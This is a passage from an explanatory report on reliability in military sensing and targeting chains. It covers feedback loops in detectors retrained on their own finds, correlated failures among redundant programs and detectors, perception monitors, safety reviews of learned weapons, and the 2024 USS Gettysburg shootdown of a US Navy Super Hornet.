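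Even the ranking can be wrong if the model's influence varies between sectors. Suppose two sectors have the same true signal, contributing 0.1 to each outcome, but β is 0.5 in the first and 0.8 in the second, perhaps because analysts in the second trust the software more. Without a penalty, the predictions settle at 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.1/0.2 = 0.5. The loop is stable in both sectors, but the second appears two and a half times as dangerous as the first.

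*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulation with a similar result. The model started without bias, but its recommendations raised or lowered the probability of the outcome it was predicting by 20 per cent. Its error grew for about 10,000 steps, then levelled off at around 0.2 in opposite directions for two groups of users. An engineer who checked only whether the model had stopped changing would have missed this error.

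Hardt's theorem also assumes that every kind of case keeps appearing in the data, even if rarely. The drone that spends all day in the north collects no data from the south, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the south.

### What is known about combat footage

Ukraine has built a large archive, Avengers AI Labs, for training military detectors. In August 2026 Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access. *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that thousands of cameras and infrared sensors across the battlefield supply the images. Ukraine's Defence Ministry says systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time.

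The 70 per cent figure may be too high because it leaves out targets that nobody found. If the systems help to identify 700 of 1,000 known targets, but another 500 are in places where drones never flew, the systems help to identify only 47 per cent of all targets.

The Decoder's *Ukraine opens its battlefield data to allies to train AI models* quotes the defence minister at the time, Mykhailo Fedorov, on "millions of annotated images collected during tens of thousands of combat flights", and reports that the datasets are constantly updated. Trained systems scan the drone feeds while new footage keeps entering the archive. If the systems' detections determine which footage is added, there is a feedback loop, but the public reports do not establish whether they do.

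Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, which relays New York Times reporting, describes labelled footage of tanks, artillery, infantry and aircraft, by day and night, but doesn't say who labelled it. It also doesn't mention any sampling of areas where drones seldom fly. The archive includes moments when drones were hit, but the article doesn't say whether the result of a strike ever becomes a label. This matters because if a crew destroys a vehicle that the detector called a missile launcher, and the file then records a destroyed launcher, the detector's guess is treated as confirmation that it was right.

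Outside companies may find it hard to work out which terrain or seasons are missing from the data, because they work inside a closed computing environment where they can't directly access the whole archive or download the raw footage. These restrictions are a sensible way to protect secrets. The head of one company told the newspaper that false signals during training were below 5 per cent, but that figure doesn't measure how many vehicles the model failed to find.

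*Ukraine War Videos Become Training Ground for Military AI* (Zavadska, 2026) reports that a separate dataset, open to authorised users in NATO countries and Ukraine, gained more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war. The supplier, Enabled Intelligence, claims that the footage comes already labelled, which spares customers much of the manual work of classifying and validating images (Mediafax, *Peste o jumătate de milion de ore de înregistrări*). Its chief executive, Peter Kant, stresses that the footage is real, not simulated. However, it covers only places where somebody sent a drone, and customers who skip validation lose a chance to notice wrong labels.

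People who label images may also rely on a model. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns of feedback loops that arise when human annotators delegate their work to AI models or are influenced by using them. Hardt's results for language models trained on a mixture of real and model-written text suggest how long the resulting errors could last. Suppose labellers judge one image in ten afresh and accept the model's label for the rest. If each version trains only on the newest labels, the inherited error halves in about seven rounds. If engineers keep every old label in the training data, the total number of rounds has to grow about a thousandfold for the error to halve. The error never shrinks if labellers accept all of the model's labels.

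Project Maven's detectors for drone video depend on choices about where to fly and what to label. Labellers can work only with footage of places the drones visited.

### Why past data agree, and what random looks add

Engineers normally test a detector on recordings they kept out of training. If all the recordings were selected using earlier detections, the test set has the same gaps as the training set. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback loops, includes cases where a model's earlier predictions shaped both its training data and its validation data.

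Suppose an army faces 100 vehicles, 50 in the open and 50 under camouflage nets. Its detector finds 80 per cent of those in the open and 20 per cent of those under nets, and artillery destroys every vehicle it finds. The archive gains records of 40 vehicles in the open and 10 under nets, while 10 in the open and 40 under nets survive. The detector scores 100 per cent on the archive, because the archive contains only vehicles it found, but at the same rates it would find only 16 of the 50 survivors.

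Testing on newer recordings doesn't help if the same process selected them. De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, describe outcome, relabelling and retraining as one continuous cycle in government systems. They argue that once a model is in use, nobody can observe what would have happened without it. That is too pessimistic for sensors, because planners can choose some observations at random.

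In the two-sector example, planners could assign 5 per cent of the drone's time, or half an hour a day, by lottery. After 40 days the drone would have spent about ten hours in each sector and counted about 20 vehicles in each. Chance alone would typically move each count by four or five, so the sample would probably reveal a sector with twice the traffic but not one with 10 per cent more. Because planners know the odds of the lottery, they can also weight the results correctly. The lottery takes the drone away from known threats for half an hour a day, which is usually acceptable for a headquarters but not for a ship under attack.

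Even with random looks, people have to view randomly chosen footage in full, including clips in which the detector found nothing, to learn what it misses. They may still overlook a well-hidden vehicle, so independent ground truth is better. An army could drive 50 of its own vehicles through the southern woods, log their positions and count how many the detector finds. If it finds 30, the army has measured the 60 per cent detection rate that it couldn't see in the archive. The test works only for vehicles and camouflage the army can copy.

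### The three questions applied to steered sensors

Every component in the two-sector example meets its specification, at least before retraining. The drone goes where the planners send it, the detector finds what passes beneath it, and the database stores each detection correctly. An attack through the unwatched sector would be what Leveson calls a component-interaction accident. The retrained detector might also pass its test, since the test writers would have used the same archive.

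Ensign and colleagues published the feedback mechanism and a correction for it in 2018, and the warnings have been fairly specific since then. A developer who retrains a detector on its own finds without recording where the sensors looked could hardly claim that nobody had foreseen the result. It is harder to predict how an enemy's hiding habits would combine with a particular archive.

Comparing two detectors trained on the same archive is a weak cross-check, because the same scenes are scarce in both detectors' training data. If they also share the tasked sensor, neither reports anything from a sector where it was not pointed, so there is nothing to compare. A log of where and when each sensor was pointed would at least let the display mark that sector as unsearched.

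## What redundant detectors and monitors can check

Two detectors trained on the same archive tend to miss the same vehicles, so comparing them reveals little. In the 1980s, John Knight of the University of Virginia and Nancy Leveson, then at the University of California, Irvine, tested the assumption that components built separately by different people check each other better. They used software that decided when to launch an interceptor. Their programs followed written rules rather than learning from data, but the result applies to any chain that relies on one component to check another.

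### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs and selects the majority answer. Supporters expected separately written programs to contain different mistakes, so that few inputs would cause more than one of them to fail.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students each write a program from a specification that originally came from an aerospace company. Nine students were in Virginia and eighteen in California, and all were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read up to 100 simulated radar echoes, checked them against 15 conditions, such as whether a group of echoes fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to allow a launch.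 Every program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, the "gold" version, which had been through several million tests.

Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when only about 126 would be expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed at once on two inputs.

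Some pairs were almost useless as checks on each other. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. The correlation between their failures is about 0.59. Other pairs were much better. Of the 90 cross-university pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 54 had no failures on the same input.

Knight and Leveson counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results was wrong, so two programs that failed on the same test might still have given different answers, which a voter could detect. But the launch decision was a yes or a no, so two programs that both got it wrong necessarily agreed.

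They found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. One task was to determine whether three echoes lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle at any one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of those cases. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The specification described the task correctly, so it didn't cause the mistake.

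### The critics and the value of a vote

Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment as a small classroom exercise with casual development methods and too little testing. In a UCLA experiment with stricter rules, six teams' programs contained 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair was identical.

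Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a voter compares outputs, not faults. In their experiment, many coincident failures occurred because the same unusual inputs triggered seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the programs. The UCLA group had not published any test of whether its programs failed together, and its count of identical faults could not show whether they did. The students' programs were small, as the critics said, averaging 554 lines, but the UCLA program in the same language had only 1,288, and both are tiny compared with the software of a real weapon.

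The best answer to the critics came from a NASA project described in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, the project's 20 programs, run on 921,000 inputs, also failed together too often for their failures to be independent. One of the critics, John Kelly, was on the project team.

Voting still helped in both experiments. The last column below is a rough calculation from the average failure rates.

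| Experiment | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, vote of three | Expected from a vote if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 700 | 40 | About 1 |
| NASA | 6,000 | 200 | About 110 |

Voting among three of Knight and Leveson's programs was about 17 times more reliable than using one program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have been several hundred times more reliable. NASA's programs came much closer to the improvement expected from independent failures. A buyer therefore can't take the correction for shared failures from one project and apply it to another, and has to measure how often the actual components fail together.

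The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made programs much cheaper to write, so people have started to generate many versions from one specification. If the same model writes every version, they may share more mistakes than the 27 students' versions did.

### The arithmetic of a shared miss

Suppose two detectors each miss 5 per cent of targets. If p is that miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss the same target is

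p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.0025 + 0.5 × 0.0475, or about 2.6 per cent.

| Correlation | Both miss | Second misses when the first has missed | Detectors disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 100% | Never |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second detector roughly halves the misses, whereas an independent one would cut them to a twentieth. The last column shows why agreement is a misleading measure of a pair's reliability. The correlated pair disagrees half as often as the independent pair, so it looks more dependable in daily use, but it misses ten times as many targets.

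Detectors that share no parts or training data can still make correlated errors, because some targets are harder than others. Suppose each detector misses 1 per cent of easy targets and 41 per cent of hard ones, such as small or half-hidden vehicles, and one target in ten is hard. Each detector then misses 5 per cent of targets overall. Even if the detectors' misses are independent within each group, both miss the same target 1.7 per cent of the time. That is almost seven times the 0.25 per cent predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates. Knight and Leveson suggested much the same explanation for the failures their programs had in common, since some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone.

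False labels work the same way. If two classifiers each mistake 2 per cent of friendly aircraft for missiles, a weapon that requires both to agree will mislabel 0.04 per cent of them if the errors are independent. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it will mislabel about 1 per cent, or about 25 times as many.

Sculley and colleagues warned that improving one detector can make a pair perform worse, so a less accurate second detector is sometimes the better choice. But a second detector that misses 15 per cent of targets, independently of the first, will disagree with the first on almost one target in five, and somebody has to decide which is right each time.

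### Finding the faulty module from failed comparisons

A monitor can automate those comparisons across a whole chain. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) adapts a method developed for machines with many processors, in which all processors do the same calculation and each compares its answer with those of some others. The modules in a car's perception system do different jobs, but many of their outputs can be compared. For example, a car can estimate its own motion from its cameras, from its lidar and from its accelerometers. If two of these estimates differ too much, the test that compares them fails.

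When one module tests another and the test fails, at least one of the two is faulty. The pattern of passed and failed tests, called the syndrome, may show which. To identify every faulty module when there are up to t of them, a system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, and each must be tested by at least t others. A third condition concerns how the tests connect groups of modules. A system of three modules can therefore identify at most one fault. A system of five can identify two if it has enough tests, but only one if the modules form a ring and each tests only the next.

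In the simplest case, a camera, a lidar and a radar each report whether a pedestrian is ahead, and the monitor compares each pair of reports. It flags as faulty the smallest set of modules that would explain the disagreements.

| Situation | Camera and lidar | Camera and radar | Lidar and radar | Monitor blames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian present, camera misses | Fail | Fail | Pass | Camera, correctly |
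| Pedestrian present, camera and lidar miss | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar, wrongly |
| Road empty, radar reports a ghost | Pass | Fail | Fail | Radar, correctly |
| Pedestrian present, all three miss | Pass | Pass | Pass | Nothing |

When the camera and lidar share an error, they outvote the radar even though the radar is right. The test results are identical to those for a radar ghost on an empty road, so no algorithm could distinguish the two cases from these tests alone. This doesn't violate the monitor's guarantee, which covers only one fault, because here there are two. But the guarantee doesn't estimate how often two modules will fail together, which depends on how correlated their errors are. An enemy who deceives several fused sensors at once can also make them agree on something false.

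Sensor fusion complicates the vote further because its output isn't independent of the sensors. Suppose a monitor finds that the camera disagrees with both the lidar and the fused result. The camera may be wrong, or a lidar error may have corrupted the fused result. A monitor designed to find the fewest faults will identify the camera as faulty, although one bad lidar reading could explain both disagreements. Designers can reduce this bias by building into the monitor how likely fusion is to repeat an error in its inputs.

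### Monitors on simulated roads

In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) tried such monitors in a simulator on Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Apollo's camera and lidar detectors are neural networks, and a separate stage fuses their results with those of a radar. The monitor compared the number, positions and types of obstacles for every pair among the camera, lidar, radar and fused outputs, which gave 18 tests for 16 possible faults.

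How many simultaneous faults the monitor could provably identify depended on the quality of the tests:

| If a fault is present, the test | Faults it can always identify |
|---|---|
| Always fails | 5 |
| Always fails, unless everything it compares is faulty | 3 |
| May pass or fail | 0 |

The middle row covers the case where two classifiers make the same mistake because they learned from similar data. The bottom row describes the easiest kind of test to build, which one of the monitors in the experiment assumed. That monitor can still work well in practice, but it has no guarantee.

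The simulated scenes included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a truck, an overturned lorry and two turkeys on the road, at different times of day and in different weather. The best monitor, a probabilistic model that had learned how reliable each test was, gave the right status for 93.3 per cent of the possible faults. A crude rule that attributed faults to whichever module the designers trusted less reached 92.4 per cent. These figures also count every working component that the monitor did not flag. At the trade-off Antonante and colleagues report, the probabilistic model found only 67 per cent of the faults present, and 85 per cent of the faults it reported were real.

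Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was the more accurate way to tell whether anything was wrong. It was right 89.1 per cent of the time, compared with 76.7 per cent for the probabilistic model, which sometimes dismissed a failed test as a false alarm. The simple alarm may therefore be better for a crew that only needs to know when to distrust the display, but an engineer looking for the cause of a fault needs the probabilistic model. Nearly all the methods took less than four milliseconds, so computing time isn't an obstacle to either.

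In another simulated scene, a deer crossed the road ahead of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so the monitor correctly raised an alarm about the mismatch. As the car came closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. The lidar missed it too. Because of this shared error, the camera and lidar both indicated a clear road for a few metres of the approach, and the monitor raised no alarm.

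A check over time might have helped, because the radar had already detected the deer. The monitors can test whether an obstacle vanishes while it should still be in view. Another test, which Antonante and colleagues take from earlier research, requires that an object confidently labelled a cyclist keep that label for the next five frames. A similar rule would have flagged the changing labels in Tempe. In the experiment, combining two moments in time raised the best monitor's accuracy only from 93.3 to 93.6 per cent, but it made identifying particular faulty outputs noticeably more reliable.

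### When redundancy adds failures

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan (2004) argues that extra safeguards can make a system less safe. He gives three reasons why hiring more guards at nuclear sites, the obvious response to the attacks of September 2001, can backfire.

Redundant safeguards are vulnerable to common-mode error, in which one cause disables several of them together or an added safeguard disables the others. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. In a sensing chain, the added part may cause the problem. On the Uber test car in Tempe, for example, the radar in the factory-installed braking system could have interfered with Uber's own radar.

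Sagan calls the second reason social shirking, meaning that people take less care when they think somebody else is watching. Two headquarters that can each veto a launch may each assume the other has examined the track. With automatic detectors, this risk is limited to the people who test or supervise them.

His third reason, overcompensation, is that people who feel safer take more risks. A commander with a second detector might let the battery fire with less delay, or assign one operator to watch two screens. If the two detectors' errors are correlated, the added risk can easily outweigh the small gain in detection.

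Matthew Bunn, who also studies nuclear security, largely agrees. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), he accepts that guards should not be treated as spare parts that don't affect one another, and extends the point to any safety-critical job with several people. But he adds that a larger group makes it possible to require two people for sensitive actions. More people can therefore help if the organisation gives them different duties and requires each person's approval.

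Knight and Leveson concluded that designers shouldn't leave diversity to chance, not that it was useless. They point out that hardware engineers look for common causes of failure and change their designs to remove them. In a sensing chain, this might mean pairing a camera with a radar instead of a second camera, training classifiers on separately collected data, or checking a neural network's label against a hand-written limit on speed.

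Close monitoring limits this kind of diversity. The UCLA programs had to stop at fixed points so that a voter could compare their intermediate results, and if one program went wrong, the others supplied it with new internal values. All of them therefore had to calculate the same quantities in much the same order. The UCLA group acknowledged that the comparison points restricted the programmers' choices. A designer who wants to compare two trackers at every stage will similarly need trackers with the same stages, which makes them more likely to share a weakness.

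Diverse redundancy is also easiest to use where there is a safe response to disagreement. On the Airbus A310, two different programs controlled the slats and flaps, and if their outputs differed for too long, the system disconnected and backup procedures took over. Swedish railway signals turned red when two programs disagreed. An air-defence battery can hold fire when its detectors disagree about whether an object is an airliner or a missile, but if it is a missile, the crew may be killed.

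### Which check can see which interaction

Cross-checks can detect some interactions between components. A consistency check works when the chain already contains two pieces of information that conflict. If two pieces agree because they share a source or an error, only something outside the chain can reveal that. Other interactions happen only when the whole system runs.

| Interaction | What can reveal it | Reason |
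|---|---|---|
| A label that keeps changing, or a "ballistic missile" flying at an aircraft's speed | Consistency check | The chain already holds the conflicting data |
| One sensor misses what another sees | Consistency check | The reports differ |
| Two detectors miss the same kind of target | Outside reference | The reports agree |
| A station receives its own track back over the network | Outside reference, or a record of sources | Both stations hold the same position |
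| A better upstream model harms a detector | Whole-system test | The new model passes its own test |
| Two radars disturb each other | Whole-system test | Each works properly alone |
| An unknown headquarters uses a tracker's output | Whole-system test, if it includes that headquarters | The maintainers don't know whom to ask |

An outside reference is any information that did not come through the same chain, such as a target whose position the testers know or a person looking out of the window. It must be independent of the error being checked for. The gold program was the reference for the 27 student programs, though Knight and Leveson acknowledge that all 28 could conceivably have shared an undetected fault.

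Better records can move an interaction up the table. For example, source tags make double counting show up as an ordinary inconsistency, because the same measurement appears on both lists. Keeping better records may be cheaper than buying another sensor.

Whole-system tests have the opposite weakness. They can in principle reveal any interaction among the parts they include, but only if it happens during the test. An average pair of Knight and Leveson's programs failed together 13 times in a million inputs. Testers would need about 230,000 inputs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one joint failure, and the acceptance test had 200. A simulator can run that many cases overnight, but nobody can run them with real aircraft and radars, so testers have to choose the cases in which they expect the parts to interfere.

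### Safety reviews of learned weapons

The US Navy's weapons need approval from the Naval Ordnance Safety and Security Activity (NOSSA), which follows a Pentagon safety standard called MIL-STD-882E. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) explains how learned components make that process harder to apply. Reviewers list each of a weapon's functions and ask how it might fail and what would happen if it did. For critical functions, the standard requires a meticulous check of the code. That is impractical for a neural network, because its behaviour is determined by learned values rather than by code a reviewer can read.

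The paper, which is not official guidance, lists 31 causes of failure in learned components, from mislabelled training data to operators who trust the system too much. It pairs each cause with each of a weapon's 15 or more functions, from transport to detonation, which gives reviewers at least 465 combinations to assess. A list that covered interactions between failures would be longer, since 465 single failures form 107,880 possible pairs. Most of these pairs are surely harmless or impossible, but a review that takes failures one at a time cannot find the harmful ones.

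In one of the paper's examples, a ship downloads a routine data update for a weapon over a connection that keeps dropping out. The checksums that should confirm the file arrived intact are misplaced, and the crew believes the update worked. The weapon might now malfunction, and the crew has no way to find out.

Nagy and Miller recommend adding a person to each critical learned function, which lowers its criticality rating and removes the need for the code check. They decide where to add the person through interdependence analysis, in which an analyst divides a mission into tasks and uses colours to rate how well the machine and the person can each perform or support them. The person must be able to observe what the machine is doing, predict its next step and redirect it. In their example, the operator of a package-delivery robot can take over the steering, confirm the recipient by eye or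 switch from a learned recognition method to a traditional one.

The analysis is useful because it requires designers to specify what the person will see and do. It identifies tasks that only one performer can do, and the switch to a traditional method gives the operator a second result to compare, produced in a different way. But it covers interactions between people and machines, not those among learned components. A person checking the machine can also repeat its error. The Patriot crews had the authority to hold fire, but most of what they knew about the aircraft came from the system that had mislabelled it. Before lowering a function's criticality because a person supervises it, a reviewer should ask where that person's information comes from and how many seconds they have to use it.

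### The three questions applied to redundant detectors

The faulty student programs had all passed the acceptance test but did not meet their specification. Their coincident failures were therefore ordinary component failures with a common cause, and neither Perrow's system accident nor Leveson's component interaction describes them well. The deer is harder to classify because nobody had specified which animals Apollo's detectors must recognise. The lidar and camera may both have met their specifications, and the monitor correctly reported that they agreed.

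Evidence published in 1986 suggests that multiplying the failure rates of two similar components may give a far too optimistic estimate of how often both fail. That evidence is general, so engineers can learn which targets a particular camera and lidar will both miss only by testing the pair on the same scenes and counting joint errors.

Comparing version 8 with version 20 would have been a poor check on version 8's launch decision, while many other programs would have caught its mistakes. This difference appeared only after a million tests against an outside reference, which suggests that designers should choose redundant detectors by how often they fail together as well as by their individual scores.

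## The USS Gettysburg shootdown of 2024

A warship has several ways to tell a friendly jet from an incoming missile, but they protect the jet only if they rarely fail together. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, most of the methods available to the American cruiser USS Gettysburg were impaired at the same time. The ship fired at two US Navy F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea and destroyed one. Both of the downed jet's crew members ejected and survived.

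The Gettysburg belongs to the same class as the Vincennes and also uses the Aegis combat system. Officials have described faults in software code, but no public account of the shootdown mentions a machine-learning component.

The Navy released its 152-page investigation on 4 December 2025 with much of the text blacked out. It was the most heavily redacted of four reports on the Truman's deployment, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps*. Passages quoted in the press cover the main findings but leave some technical questions unanswered.

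### Two missiles in about a minute

The Truman had launched its first strikes on Houthi forces in Yemen that evening. The Houthis answered with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles, sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment* that the strike group then spent several hours defending itself. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object.

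According to Air Force Times, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had landed when the Super Hornets approached. The ship's displays showed the two jets as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. A jet coming in to land on a carrier flies low and towards the ships, as an anti-ship missile would. It also slows down, which most such missiles don't, but the public accounts do not include what speed the cruiser's screens showed.

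The crew of the first jet, a tanker, saw a missile rise from the cruiser at about 23:25 GMT. They assumed it was chasing a drone until it turned towards them. The crew of another Super Hornet, which had just refuelled from the tanker, saw the tanker explode and then saw a second missile coming. They accelerated and got ready to eject, but the missile passed about 30 metres away. The Gettysburg also targeted a third friendly aircraft but didn't fire at it.

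### The state of each identity source

The Gettysburg could identify an aircraft from its IFF reply or over Link 16, a data network that ships and aircraft share. Each aircraft on Link 16 regularly sends its own position and identity in a message called a PPLI (Precise Participant Location and Identification). The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) could supply a shared picture, with tracks built from the measurements of several units. The ship's SPY-1 radar and an E-2D radar aircraft overhead could track a jet so that an identity established earlier stayed attached to it.

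The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes most of what is public about the condition of these systems. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* by February 2025, before the investigation came out. His account relied on unnamed sources.

| Source of identity | State that night | Account |
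|---|---|---|
| IFF | Malfunctioning, after frequent intermittent faults | The War Zone, quoting investigators |
| Link 16 | Down for about three hours in the evening, then restored; an unspecified problem with PPLI messages | Air Force Times and The War Zone |
| CEC | Disputed: running but not matching IFF replies to tracks, or down | The War Zone; Eyer |
| SPY-1 radar | Reduced coverage while a helicopter landed, until shortly before the firing | The War Zone |
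| E-2D aircraft | Unspecified radar trouble | The War Zone |

The Link 16 network came back just after 21:00, more than two hours before the ship fired, so its loss doesn't explain the mistake by itself. The PPLI problem could explain why an aircraft still had no identity, and Eyer gives two possible causes. He repeats a report that the jet was not transmitting on Link 16 at the time, but he also writes that the ship's software sometimes delayed incoming PPLI messages. An operator would see no identity in either case, but the Navy would have to fix the aircraft in the first and the cruiser in the second.

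The accounts of CEC conflict. Eyer writes that it was down that night, that the crew knew, and that nobody had reported it. The investigators, as quoted by The War Zone, listed "IFF not correlating with CEC" among the symptoms that watchstanders (the sailors on duty at the consoles) had seen. That suggests CEC was running at least some of the time, since IFF would otherwise have had nothing to correlate with. But the investigators were describing recurring faults, so the symptom doesn't show whether CEC was running when the ship fired. In their judgement on the captain, they also named a deficiency in "CDEC", an abbreviation the article does not explain. CEC and IFF clearly did not work together reliably during the deployment, but it remains unclear whether CEC was available at 23:25.

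Eyer is also too confident when he claims that a working CEC would have eliminated the chance of a friendly-fire shot. CEC could have used other units' radars to keep a steady track of the jet, but the crew would still have needed the correct identity for that track. Matching IFF replies to CEC tracks had been one of the problems.

### What the IFF faults meant at the console

The press accounts name the IFF symptoms without defining them, but the ordinary meanings of the terms explain most of them. "Video" here means the marks that replies produce on an operator's screen, so stale video shows old replies. If a jet flies at 150 metres per second and its mark is 20 seconds old, the mark appears three kilometres behind the jet. The operator might not connect the mark with the jet, or might mistake an old reply for a current one.

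Mode 5 is the encrypted form of IFF that succeeded the Mode 4 used in 2003. If the screen doesn't show Mode 5 replies, an aircraft that answers every query correctly looks the same as one that never answers. Where IFF did not correlate with CEC, the reply could have reached the ship and even appeared on a screen, but the software had not attached it to the shared track, so someone looking at that track would still have seen an unknown contact. Watchstanders also reported "spiral tracks", presumably tracks that curled across the display when no aircraft was flying that way.

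Most of these faults could look like an aircraft that had failed to reply, and a crew that doesn't know about the fault will read too much into the silence. Suppose a crew thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a contact is a missile, and then sees no IFF reply. Missiles never reply. If the equipment normally shows replies from 98 per cent of friendly aircraft, the chance of a missile rises to about 85 per cent, but if a fault hides half of those replies, it rises only to 18 per cent (all figures invented):

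- working IFF: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02) = 0.85
- faulty IFF: 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 0.18

A new watch had just taken over in the Gettysburg's combat information center, where the crew follow contacts and control weapons. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know the IFF was malfunctioning. Investigators blamed "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16 were working, and criticised the crew for relying too much on the ship's technology.

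If the crew also see no PPLI message, and believe that Link 16 is as reliable as working IFF and independent of it, their estimate rises from 85 to 99.6 per cent. But if a single fault hides both the IFF reply and the PPLI message, the missing message adds no information and the chance is still 18 per cent.

Eyer writes that Mode 5 replies, PPLI messages and electronic-warfare reports all passed through the Command and Decision subsystem of Aegis and sometimes got stuck there. If he is right, three apparently separate checks were open to a common-cause failure. The investigators' published statements support him on the IFF and PPLI deficiencies but don't confirm where in the software those deficiencies arose.

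### Who knew the jets were friendly

Several people had correct information about the aircraft, and some of them were on the Gettysburg.

| Correct information | Who had it | Why it did not stop the firing | Account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue (friendly) symbols on a supposed missile | The strike group's lawyer | Noticed at 23:25, when the firing had begun or was about to | Air Force Times |
| The jet's identity, announced by radio | At least one person on the carrier | Not forceful or persistent enough to be heard over the noise | Eyer |
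| "Stop shooting at us" on a voice circuit | Anyone listening | Calls to cease fire went unheard or ignored | Air Force Times and The War Zone |
| A positive Mode 5 reply | One operator on the Gettysburg | The ship later redetected the jet and labelled it a missile | Eyer |
| The jet's own radar emissions | Another operator on the Gettysburg | He reported them by pressing a button, and the report got stuck in the software | Eyer |

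The blue symbols show that at least one display in the strike group had the right identity for a contact that the cruiser was treating as a missile. The public accounts mention no automatic alarm for a mismatch between the two displays, so a person had to notice the difference and persuade others in time.

According to Eyer, the operator received the jet's Mode 5 reply before the ship shut down a large part of its radar so the helicopter could land safely. The radar later found the jet again. If the software then started a new track, the earlier reply would have stayed with the old one, much as Uber's system lost Elaine Herzberg's speed before the Tempe crash when it treated her as a new object. Eyer does not say whether this happened.

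Eyer writes that before any missile launch, the system automatically sends a Mode 5 query and will not fire at an aircraft that gives a valid reply. If the IFF fails and no valid reply arrives, this safeguard does not block the launch. He also writes that the ship, when under attack, was to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". Each identity source that failed therefore made the ship more likely to fire.

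Such a rule makes sense against cruise missiles, because a crew that waits for proof of hostility may not have time to defend the ship. But it assumes that friendly aircraft can nearly always identify themselves. A crew that knows its IFF is unreliable can ask the carrier which aircraft are about to land or require a second person to confirm an unknown contact, but the Gettysburg's new watch didn't know that it needed these precautions.

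The strike group's admiral, and the battle watch captain acting for him, could also countermand any of the cruiser's engagements. The watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report at 23:25. The Gettysburg had launched both missiles by 23:26, so an order near the end of those five minutes would have been too late to stop either launch. According to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, the investigators still concluded that the admiral should have stopped the second shot. He would have had about a minute at most to do so, and would have had to act on the first sign of trouble.

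### Training, backup and the captain's decision

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives the official causes as a lack of integrated training between the Gettysburg and the strike group, a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser, and a lack of cohesion across the group. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for speaking up, and persisting, when a colleague or superior seems to be making a mistake.

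The Gettysburg was in charge of the strike group's air defence but had sailed with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that the Navy had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days because it was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. One strike-group official told investigators that they never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else, and that they just moved down the list.

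The cruiser, which had rejoined the group in the Red Sea only days earlier, took no part in planning the strikes. Members of its watch team didn't understand when the strikes would take place, how the aircraft would return or how the Houthis might respond. The carrier's air wing had written a briefing on air defence, but the air and missile defence commander had not fully approved it and not every unit received it. The crew's belief that all the jets had landed therefore stemmed partly from problems well before the IFF failed. An accurate list of aircraft still in the air would have been a useful check, because it didn't depend on IFF, Link 16 or any radar.

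Investigators found that people across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". This is more plausible for the group as a whole than for any one person. The lawyer saw blue symbols and, by Eyer's account, one operator had an IFF reply and another had recognised the jet's radar. Each had part of the evidence that the jet was friendly, and the captain needed someone to put it together and say so loudly.

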